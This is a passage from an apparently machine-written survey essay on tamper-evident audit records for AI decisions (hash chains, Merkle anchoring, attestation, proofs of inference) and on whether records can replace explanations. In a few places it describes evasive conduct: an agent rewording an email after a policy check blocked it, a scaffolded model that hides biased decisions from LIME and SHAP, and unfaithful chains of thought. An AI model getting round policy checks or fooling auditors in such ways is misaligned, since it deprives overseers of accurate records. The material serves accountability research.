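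To get a trusted timestamp, the lender sends the hash of an entry to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the entry. The timestamp proves to anyone who trusts the authority that the entry existed by that time. A timestamp from the day of the refusal would show that the lender did not write the entry after the applicant complained, but one from a month later would not. Nian and colleagues similarly point out that signing a record late cannot show that nobody altered it beforehand.

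### Merkle trees and outside anchoring

A lender with a million log entries may need to prove that one of them is in the log without showing the others. A Merkle tree makes this cheap. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are h1 to h4, the root is

H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4)).

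To prove that entry 2 is in the tree, the lender supplies the entry, h1 and H(h3, h4). The verifier hashes the entry to get h2, combines it with h1, combines the result with H(h3, h4), and compares the final hash with the root. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree. A tree with a million entries needs 20 levels, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, so the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, 640 bytes in total. Anyone with a copy of the root they trust can check the proof.

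The lender still has to put the root somewhere that it can't later change, a step known as anchoring. The published root is a commitment, which binds the lender to the entries without revealing them. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one value for every batch of 100 events. If M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t, the published value is

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)).

Because each value depends on the one before, nobody can remove a whole batch unnoticed. With anchoring, the system detected every fork, edit, deletion and reordering in the tests. An insider could still rewrite events that the system has not yet anchored. At one event per second, a batch of 100 gives the insider up to 100 seconds to do this.

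The lender could anchor its roots with an auditor, a timestamping authority, or a transparency log, a public register whose operator only adds entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a blockchain and argue that it is the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. Verifiers still have to trust that the blockchain keeps running and that nobody can rewrite it. The estimated cost for 100,000 events is $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. But they accept that a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree on an auditor in advance. A lender and its regulator usually can, so a blockchain seems most useful in disputes between companies that have no common supervisor.

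### Attested hardware

Some processors support remote attestation. They isolate a program from the rest of the machine, hash its code, and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor elsewhere can compare this hash with that of a published program. A match proves that the published program was running in the protected environment. Song points out that the auditor still has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the guarantee also does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze.

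Attestation can make it harder to leave runs out of the log. If every run of the lender's model had to pass through an attested program that logs it, the auditor would no longer depend on the lender's staff to log their runs. The employee's run at 10:01 would have left an entry, unless he had used another copy of the model. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose such a gateway as future work, and they warn that someone with a stolen attestation key could still defeat it.

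### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference shows mathematically, without special hardware, that a given model produced a given output from a given input. If it reveals nothing about the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, it can serve as a zero-knowledge proof. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a recent system, though one without zero knowledge. It works in four steps:

1. Solberg converts the model into a version that calculates only with whole numbers. Ordinary models round their results in ways that vary with the hardware and workload, so two honest runs can differ.
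2. The provider runs this version and commits to its weights and intermediate results.
3. Equations connect those results, so that every multiplication, rounding and choice of token has to follow from the numbers before it.
4. Random challenges combine the equations into a manageable number of checks. If any step was wrong, the checks would almost certainly fail. Solberg puts the error at 2^−103 for each round, under an idealised model of the hash function.

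Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without trusting the provider or a chip manufacturer, but they have to trust the cryptography and know that the commitment belongs to the right model. For the loan, such a proof would stop the lender from attributing a decision by version 7 to version 6. It would not show why version 7 refused, although the lender could prove a second run without the postcode flag in the same way, and related methods can prove that an explanation was computed correctly.

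These proofs have become much faster, but the figures come from different hardware and are only roughly comparable:

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, on 32 CPU threads |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, on one GPU |
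| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches, on one GPU |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), and the DeepProve figure comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). FlashProve is Anthropic's system, and Solberg describes it as related work. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *zkAgent* that a proof for an entire run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

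Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes a single processor core 19 seconds to check. A lender could probably afford this for each loan decision. A hospital might struggle, because the 40,000-token patient record in the allergy case is more than twice as long as the longest text Solberg tested. The proving work for a model's attention mechanism also grows with the square of the text's length. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so the system currently suits open-weight models.

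FlashProve hides the weights and handles a much larger model, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Song reports that proving on one GPU takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment on eight GPUs takes to process the input. Solberg reports that the default setting proves only one token per window of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but if a provider cuts the reply short, the proof still succeeds for the shorter version.

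Song mainly objects that FlashProve and older systems such as zkLLM prove a whole-number version of the model instead of the one providers normally run. When the two versions disagree, an honest provider cannot prove the answer it gave. Sable also relies on a whole-number version, and Solberg found that for Qwen2.5-32B it chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Solberg proposes that the provider serve the whole-number version to customers as well. The loss of quality may be acceptable, because on two newer models the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

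Sampling is another way to reduce the computation required. Under the protocol by Anchuri and colleagues, the provider commits to a complete trace of the calculation, and the verifier inspects only a few randomly chosen paths through it. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker because a single check can miss cheating, so the method works best where customers send many queries and a provider caught cheating faces a penalty.

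Song also uses sampling, but checks the ordinary model as the provider serves it. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, k random checks detect it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. With half of the calculation wrong and 20 checks, cheating would go undetected about once in a million attempts. At the default settings, Song's guarantee applies only when at least half of the calculation is wrong, so it does not cover a provider that skips slightly less than half on every response.

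### Proofs that an output follows a rule

A lender may want to prove that its decision was permissible without proving anything about the model. Avni, Dolev and colleagues propose proof-carrying output for this purpose in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (2026). A named authority, such as a regulator, publishes a rule φ that a computer can check. A signed input x and an output y comply if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI system returns its answer with a proof of compliance, and separate software validates the proof. Before anyone acts on the answer, the organisation commits the query, the rule, the output, the proof, the validator's version and the time to an append-only ledger. It reveals the proof only in an audit.

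Suppose the regulator's rule allows a lender to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. If the applicant's payments are 45% of income, the lender can prove that the refusal complied with the rule. The proof would be equally valid if the lender had refused because of the applicant's postcode, because the rule concerns only the input and the output. In Brandes's terms, the proof certifies a justification for the refusal but doesn't establish its explanation.

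The method is most convincing where the law already consists of exact rules, such as in tax calculation, which is one of the case studies by Avni and colleagues. They exclude free-form text, the authenticity of inputs and the correctness of the rule.

### Two designs for an audit trail

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail with three layers. The first captures events. Small programs called emitters, placed inside the software for training, deployment and monitoring, report relevant events, such as the release of a new model version or a change to a prompt template. Managers and compliance staff add approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements, for example that a licence permits the use of a dataset. The second layer stores all these events in one hash chain. The third lets auditors check the chain, filter it by model or deployment, and export the part they need.

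All events use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so an auditor can put a training run, an approval and a complaint on one timeline. If the applicant complained, the lender could quickly find out who had approved version 7 and under what conditions. The trail can also extend across companies that don't want to share their logs. A model vendor could give the lender a signed pointer containing a reference to an event in the vendor's log, hashes and a few non-sensitive details. The lender's auditor could then verify which model version the vendor had released without seeing how the vendor trained it.

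Ojewale and colleagues built a small prototype with a function that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. Anyone who controls the prototype's file could still rewrite the whole chain, so they suggest signatures and outside anchoring for stronger deployments. They acknowledge that the trail records the order of events but not their causes.

Agent Flight Recorder covers individual actions by an agent rather than the history of a model. Every event has eight fields:

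- the action that the model proposed
- the policy checks on that action
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources that the agent had consulted
- the versions of the code
- the person or agent that delegated the task

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the chain of thought out of the record because it varies between models, it may contain private material, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The international guidance from July 2026 calls for developers to log reasoning traces, so a recorder of this design would not satisfy it alone.

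The full system uses little extra time and storage, adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and it makes records easier to search. In one test, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure and looked for the relevant policy check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. However, they designed both the failures and the queries, and most of the workload was synthetic. An investigator facing a real incident may not know in advance which field to search.

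### When a record supports a verdict

Even a tamper-evident record may lack the information that an audit needs. Nian and colleagues combine the answers to their five audit questions into one verdict,

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

The letters stand for the action, its context, compliance, responsibility and the protection of the record. An audit that lacks any one of these is incomplete or untrustworthy.

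Nian and colleagues show why context matters with an agent that emails customer data. The log records a database query followed by an email, but omits that a policy check had blocked the agent's first attempt, that the agent then changed the text, and that a person approved the second version. Without a record of these steps, an auditor can't distinguish a normal email from a successful attempt to get round the policy. Logs can also obscure who was responsible. If one agent delegates a task to another, the log may name only the agent that made the final call.

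Their scale for the protection of records has four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the system is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes protect their contents.
- Level 2: a hash chain connects the entries.
- Level 3: digital signatures also allow outsiders to verify the record.

Even Level 3, the highest level, may not be enough when the party under suspicion holds the signing key. A lender, for example, could rewrite its chain and sign the new version. The tests of Agent Flight Recorder suggest that the chain also needs outside anchoring in such cases.

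A single missing field, such as the approval field in the loan example, can make a rule undecidable. The proof is short because Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only when the record contains every field the rule requires. They call the result consequential, though not deep, since one omission in a log's design affects every case the log will cover.

The definition can be stricter than an auditor needs, because a log with a missing field can sometimes prove a violation even when it can't prove compliance. Suppose a rule requires both an approved model version and a loan officer's signature, and the log has no field for signatures. If the log shows an unapproved version, the auditor can conclude that the lender broke the rule. But she can't use the log to confirm compliance, because it doesn't record whether the officer signed.

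Nian and colleagues support the framework with three kinds of evidence. An automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical by the scanner. Most involved tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. Nian and colleagues infer that systems with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not measure the quality of any log. Raw counts from such scans also need caution, because when they scanned another system, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

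They also tested a program that intercepts every tool call, checks it against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible beside the seconds a language model usually needs to respond. This is good evidence that the delay is no reason to do without protected records. The program blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, and wrongly stopped or held up 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

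The remaining experiments tested whether statistical signals hidden in the agents' text could be used to recover information after the logs were gone. In the main tests, the signals correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the agents that wrote them, but this fell to 22% to 24% in a harder test that removed all agent names. The recovered information may help assign responsibility, but it can't show whether an agent followed a policy.

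All three kinds of evidence come from tools that Nian and colleagues developed themselves, and they tested each tool separately. They have not yet done a complete audit of a deployed system that ends in a five-part verdict. They also give no guidance on how complete a record has to be to be good enough.

### What a verified record leaves open

If a clerk had typed the applicant's income as 24,000 euros instead of 42,000, the lender could still hash, sign, timestamp and anchor the wrong figure, prove that the model processed it correctly, and pass every check. Song similarly excludes the truth of information that a model receives from outside tools. Evidence that an input was false has to come from elsewhere, such as the applicant's payslips. Verification makes such evidence more useful, because the lender can't later claim to have used the right figure.

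Completeness is harder to establish. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system protects the events it records but does not guarantee that every event reaches it. Nian and colleagues define a coverage rate, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Researchers can calculate it in an experiment, where they know what the agent did, but an auditor who has only the log doesn't know how many actions are missing. The same difficulty affects whole phases of a task. If a log shows no sign of human approval, the auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that software may need to mark the start and end of each phase explicitly.

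An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with records that the lender doesn't control. If the lender rents its model, the provider's bill might show two runs for the applicant where the log shows one. A credit bureau might have recorded two enquiries. These comparisons can expose an omission but can't rule one out, since an employee might have run a copy of the model where nobody else could observe it.

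A verifiable record is also useful only if someone can obtain it. A published root is 32 bytes long and contains none of the log's entries. If the lender loses them, the root proves that a log once existed but not what was in it. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event with its own key, so the lender can give an auditor access to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. The auditor still depends on the lender's cooperation. A court could order the lender to hand over the key for a whole batch, but the auditor could then read every event in that batch. An independent custodian would reduce the dependence on the lender, but another organisation would then hold sensitive data.

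Ojewale and colleagues also ask who controls access to the logs, how long an organisation should keep them, and whether it might use them to monitor its staff. They recommend that the organisation also record each time someone inspects the logs.

Privacy limits what an organisation should record. Ojewale and colleagues advise logging as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata to full text. But in the allergy case, the auditor needed all 60 pages exactly as the model received them. If the hospital had kept only a hash of the input, she could have confirmed that a copy of the record was genuine, but without a copy she could not have checked whether page 40 was there. Nian and colleagues acknowledge but do not resolve the conflict between detailed records and data minimisation, the principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need.

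Erasure causes a related problem, because deleting the applicant's entry from a hash chain makes later checks fail. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by keeping only hashes and basic metadata in the chain and storing the encrypted contents elsewhere. The lender can then destroy the decryption key and leave the chain intact. It has to destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, because anyone who holds that key can recreate the key for each event. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European data protection law. Whether it does may depend on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals. A hash can reveal a short, predictable entry, because anyone can hash likely contents and look for a match. Erasure may also harm the applicant if she later sues, because nobody will be able to read the entry that shows what the system received.

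## The argument that records should replace explanations

A lender can prove which inputs its model received and which version refused the loan, but the proof leaves open why the model refused. Some auditors, engineers and vendors think that institutions can manage without an answer to that question. Their case rests on four premises:

1. The available explanations of complex models are unreliable.
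2. To hold an organisation accountable, people need facts about what happened, not an account of the model's mechanism.
3. Outsiders can check records, and records do not get worse as models become more capable.
4. Institutions already rely on many things that they cannot explain.

The conclusion that records should replace explanations needs one more assumption, that a record can do the job for which people wanted an explanation. If it can't, then being more reliable than an explanation doesn't make it a replacement. Each premise also has supporters who reject the conclusion, including the scholars who developed many of the ideas behind it.

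### Origins in law and robotics

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue against a different remedy, the publication of source code. Most people can't read code, and the code of a machine-learning system shows only how the software learns, not the rule it learned from the data. Even someone who understood a published rule could not tell whether the organisation had applied it to her. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to prove procedural regularity, which means that they made every decision under announced rules and applied the rules consistently. A lender would have to prove that:

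- it used the same policy for every applicant
- it fixed the policy before it knew who would apply
- the policy and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision
- no interested party controlled any random choice in the process

The main example is the US diversity visa lottery, where control over random choices matters. An official who wanted certain people to win could rerun the program until they did, and the published code would look the same as in an honest draw. Cryptographic commitments and a source of randomness outside the official's control can rule this out.

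This argument supports provable records, but Kroll and colleagues present their methods as tools for use "alongside transparency and auditing when appropriate". They treat whether a procedure relies on sound reasoning as a separate challenge. They also propose extending the methods to prove that a decision ignored a particular attribute, such as race in a credit decision. A lender that could prove its decision ignored the postcode would rule out one of the two possible explanations of the refusal, although another input might still act as a proxy for the postcode.

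*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. Its purpose is to help investigators discover "why and how" a robot caused an accident, so for Winfield and Jirotka the record is a means to an explanation. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) repeats that purpose and reports that the project had by then tested several model recorders on small robots.

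Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, come closest to the replacement view. They base their approach on English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. The courts generally ask whether the process was correct rather than whether the outcome was right. For instance, they check whether the official considered all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues note that this law imposes no general duty to give reasons. They argue that courts could review automated decisions the same way, mostly without needing an explanation of how the model works.

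Cobbe and colleagues call for records from four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it, and investigating it afterwards. For the refused loan, these would include the minutes of the meeting at which the lender decided to automate lending, the reasons for including the postcode, the tests of version 7 and the applicant's own data. But they write that explanations "have their place", for example in engineering. They object to treating the model as the whole process, when many faults come from a system's purpose or from assumptions people made while designing it.

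### Who makes the argument today

Few people outside the companies that sell record-keeping software defend the full conclusion. ISACA, the auditors' association, argues that organisations need evidence, not "abstract debate about model internals". Its article lists four things an audit trail should establish: who or what made the request, which data the system used and whether it was allowed to, which policies and controls were in force, and which model, configuration and data were active. An auditor could use all of this to find a failed access control, but the article does not claim that a refused applicant could learn from it what to change.

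In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Explainable AI Isn't Enough in Insurance*, Vepuri, a director at Prudential Finance, describes a system that sends a claim for extra review because the submitted information does not match the policy record. That explanation leaves out which version of the policy the system consulted, whether the mismatch was only a formatting difference, and whether a human reviewer agreed. Vepuri wants insurers to keep records that let them reconstruct each such case, but also to continue investing in explainability, because customers deserve meaningful information.

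In *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents*, Wright (2025) defines culpability as "a function of verifiable procedure, not interpretive motive". The preprint describes an agent that permanently stores each step of its reasoning and puts hashes of the steps on a blockchain. After an accident, an investigator would check that the agent could have reached its recorded state from its starting point, that it used only knowledge it verifiably had, and that its decision function met its specification. If any check failed, the operator would be liable.

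However, the argument concerns complex models, and Wright's agent is not one. Wright rejects trained neural networks as the agent's core and requires every output to follow from stored statements by formal rules. A record of those steps would itself be an explanation, because it would show exactly how the agent reached its conclusion.

Vendors make the boldest claims. In *The Provenance Standard*, Irons argues that explainability "degrades as models grow more capable, while provenance does not", and that provenance should therefore be the foundation of accountability. Irons's company, Mickai, sells a system that produces provenance records and has filed 101 UK patent applications. Irons calls explainability useful but offers no measurements to support the claim that it degrades.

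*Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, makes a more selective version of the argument. It suggests that explanations may be valuable for important decisions by relatively simple algorithms. For important decisions by complex ones, it suggests that regulators might instead require measures of confidence, an analysis of errors, or proof of procedural regularity. Some of these alternatives would provide evidence about how often the system is wrong, which a record of one decision does not provide.

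### Methods that failed their tests

The evidence against explanations is strongest for attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, work on any model without access to its internals. For the loan, the software would make many altered copies of the applicant's data, with different incomes, debts and postcodes, and run the lender's model f on each. It would then fit a simple model g to the results by minimising

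Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g).

Here x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) gives more weight to copies that resemble the applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. If the debt ratio has the largest weight in g, the software reports it as the main reason for the refusal.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest lender could exploit this. Many altered copies look unlike any real applicant, so a second program can learn to recognise them. The lender then uses a combined system e:

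e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real applicant, and ψ(x) otherwise.

The biased model f decides real cases, while the harmless model ψ handles queries from the explanation software. In one test, Slack and colleagues used data on 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model used only gender, and the harmless one used only loan payments as a share of income. They report that LIME and SHAP did not flag gender as important. They used the same method to hide a model's use of race in tests on two US crime datasets.

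Developers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). The attack also depends on a lender that wants to deceive, so it doesn't show that explanations of honest lenders' models are wrong. An auditor might defeat the attack by changing only the applicant's postcode to that of a real street nearby. The altered applicant would look real, so the combined system would probably treat her as it treats real applicants.

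Explanation methods also give conflicting results when nobody is cheating. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared several popular methods on the same predictions and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most. Data scientists often resolved such conflicts by rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew. One method could thus identify the applicant's debts as the main reason for the decision, while another identified her address. Because the methods define importance differently, they may disagree even when each is calculated correctly, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether reducing her debts would help.

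For images, attribution software produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the model's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these maps in two ways. They replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. They also compared maps from a normal model with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels. A useful map should differ in both tests, because it is supposed to reflect what the model learned.

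The Gradients and GradCAM methods passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues warn that people can't judge a map by eye, since an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird".

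Later work complicates this result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test when the images contained several objects and only one determined the right answer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested an image model designed to show which patches it relied on, and the model's maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights. So a test can rule out a method for a particular purpose, but it can't show that all saliency maps are worthless.

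Newer tools for language models can fail in a similar way. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into thousands of features, which researchers label with concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the tool to models with random weights. An automated scoring system rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. An understandable label is therefore poor evidence that a model learned the concept. The tests with planted hints showed that chains of thought are also unreliable explanations.

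The premise is therefore largely right about explanations that approximate a model or that a model writes about itself. It is less convincing for explanations from direct experiments. If an auditor reruns version 7 with the debt ratio at 40% and the model approves the loan, she has observed the effect of the change directly. Anthropic's researchers did something similar inside a model when they swapped "spider" for "ant".

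Advocates of records can reply that a rerun requires the exact model and input, which only a good record preserves. This is true, but the record then helps produce explanations instead of replacing them. A rerun also tests only the changes someone thought to try, and the combinations of changes quickly become too many to test.

### Explanations as aids to human judgement

Even an accurate explanation may not help its reader. Many people in medicine hope that explanations will let doctors notice when an AI system is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the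 time.

For some patients, the researchers showed the clinicians predictions from an ordinary AI model or from a deliberately biased one, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. The biased model's maps highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have been a warning.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
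|---|---|
| Ordinary AI prediction | +2.9 |
| Ordinary AI prediction with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased AI prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased AI prediction with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions. The 95% confidence interval for this improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have had no effect. Most of the clinicians did not know that AI models could have systematic biases, and training might have helped them read the maps.

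Explanations can also make people trust wrong advice. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. One group saw a box around the suspicious area, and the other saw a similar image from an earlier patient. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the box and 85.3% with the earlier image. When the advice was wrong, these figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Physicians with the box also accepted the advice faster, whether or not it was correct. Since everyone received an explanation, the study can't show how physicians would have done with advice alone.

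In the 2025 study *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The sonographers' average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's prediction, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and the effect of explanations varied from person to person, with some sonographers doing worse with them than without.

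These results are a good reason not to rely on explanations as a safeguard at the bedside, but they give little support for relying on records there instead. An audit trail would not have helped these clinicians, because a doctor with a few minutes per patient can't consult a hash chain to find out whether a diagnosis is wrong. The trials also measured immediate decisions, so they reveal little about whether an explanation would help an investigator with several weeks to study one case, or an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal.

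### Whether facts about what happened are enough

A good record is enough for some disputes, such as the one over access to executive pay. Cobbe and colleagues similarly argue that a reviewer who finds an irrelevant factor among a model's inputs can object to it without understanding what the model did with it.

But "the postcode decided this case" is also a claim about what happened, and the log does not show whether it is true. Distinguishing facts from mechanism therefore leaves out causes, which are often the facts in dispute. A list of inputs can also fail to reveal that an irrelevant factor affected the decision. If the lender removed the postcode but kept the branch where the applicant applied, the model could still infer her neighbourhood from the branch. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that such proxies are a particular problem for automated decisions.

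Accountability also requires more than fact-finding, because under Bovens's definition the actor must justify its conduct. Ojewale and colleagues accordingly want records to make both actions and justifications traceable. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, notes that one technical definition of traceability already covers the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing". But recording a reason does not establish whether it is a good one. The lender's log might link the postcode flag to a request from its risk department without showing that the request was justified.

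Brandes sets a more demanding standard for a decision record. It must be true, and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to do four things:

- explain why the decision-maker reached the result
- tell what the result may and may not be relied on for
- derive the decision again, or see exactly why that is impossible
- challenge it

By this standard, the lender's entry of "45%, postcode flagged, refused" is not enough, however well the lender protects it. Brandes requires the record to state the actual grounds for the decision, and in practice the deciding authority should write them down when it issues the decision. Otherwise, a reader can't tell them from a later rationalisation.

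Defenders of records can reply that organisations can record reasons too. This reply is strong when people made the important choice. Meeting minutes may show that the lender added the postcode because defaults were more common in some areas, a motive that no attribution method could recover from the model. The reply is weaker when the choice emerged from training. The lender can record why it bought the model and why it approved version 7, but nobody there decided how much weight this applicant's postcode should have.

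### Whether records keep up with more capable models

The integrity of a record does not depend on how capable the model is. The same hash function protects the output of a small scoring formula and the output of the largest language model, and an auditor checks both in the same way. Irons is right about this part of the comparison. Proofs of inference are an exception, because they take more computation for larger models and longer texts.

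Records may still be less useful for more complex systems. A scoring formula has perhaps a dozen inputs, and an auditor who has the formula and its inputs can work out the decision by hand. When a language model has read 60 pages, the same kind of record leaves far more possible causes for its decision. Agents make this harder because one task can involve hundreds of actions. Vepuri warns in Insurance Thought Leadership that excessive logging can bury the important evidence under millions of low-value events. Cobbe and colleagues point out that organisations can also deliberately hide a problem by disclosing too much.

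The evidence is mixed on whether explanations get worse as models become more capable. GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but model size was a poor predictor of faithfulness in Young's tests, and researchers now have tools for reading activations that they lacked for earlier models. Explanations may get better or worse in future models, depending partly on what developers choose to build.

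People can also falsify records, and checks on the record alone may not reveal it. Brandes had earlier designed a format for decision records and tested it on 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each version with a single defect. The format's built-in validation rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route for a challenge were all blank. Brandes added further checks, but a false record could still pass all of them. Because Brandes planted the defects, the test shows what such checks can miss but doesn't measure how often real records are false.

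Some evidence suggests that staff do falsify records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues about record-keeping for accountability. Most who had noticed changes in their organisation described them as positive. But some reported that colleagues adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into favourable categories, or falsified records outright. If blame depended on records alone, staff would have a stronger motive to manipulate them.

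Supporters can respond that a log at least gives an outsider something definite to check. A false entry can conflict with a payslip, a bill or another company's log, while a vague explanation may not conflict with anything. But explanations can also be specific. For example, "With debts at 40% of income, the system would have approved the loan" is a prediction that an auditor with access to the model can test in a few seconds.

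### Trust without understanding

Medicine offers the best examples of relying on things nobody can explain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that the mechanism of lithium, long used to treat bipolar disorder, remains uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by following plausible theories that turned out to be wrong. London concludes that accuracy matters more than explainability, and that regulators should restrict AI systems to the specific tasks on which developers have shown them to be accurate.

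Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map may highlight the correct part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess whether the model reacted to a sign of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. People tend to assume the interpretation they find most plausible. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore doubt that current methods can justify individual decisions to patients. They recommend validating AI systems thoroughly, but still consider explanation methods valuable for developers and auditors studying a model's overall behaviour.

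Others compare AI systems to people. The Niskanen Center quotes Vijay Pande, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who says human intelligence has always been a black box. Pande invests in technology companies, so he has an interest in light regulation, but many psychologists would agree that people often misjudge the causes of their own decisions. But people can still question a loan officer, compare her answers with her past decisions and hold her to the reasons she gave.

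Doctors trusted aspirin and lithium because of evidence that patients improved. London and Ghassemi both ask for the same kind of evidence about AI, so neither makes a case for records. Irons compares a record of an AI output with the batch number on a medicine, which ties the medicine to the factory and materials that produced it. The comparison is apt, but it counts against replacing explanations with records, because a batch number helps investigators trace a contaminated pill but doesn't show whether the drug works. Doctors need a clinical trial for that. Likewise, a lender with perfect logs could trace its decisions but would not know how often they were wrong without studying its error rates.

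Trials also measure averages. A model that is right about 95% of loan applicants may be wrong about a particular applicant, and its overall accuracy doesn't help her find out whether it was. Patients usually agree to take a drug and can stop if it doesn't help, whereas the applicant did not choose the lender's model. Evidence of accuracy therefore seems a better substitute for explanations when a doctor chooses a tool than when an institution refuses someone a benefit.

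### Rudin's alternative

Rudin (2019) accepts that explanations of complex models are unreliable but concludes that institutions should use models people can read directly, at least for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell.

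Rudin's best-known example concerns predictions of whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial tool, keeps its formula secret and may use more than 130 factors. Rudin and colleagues produced a short list of rules that predicts a new arrest in three cases:

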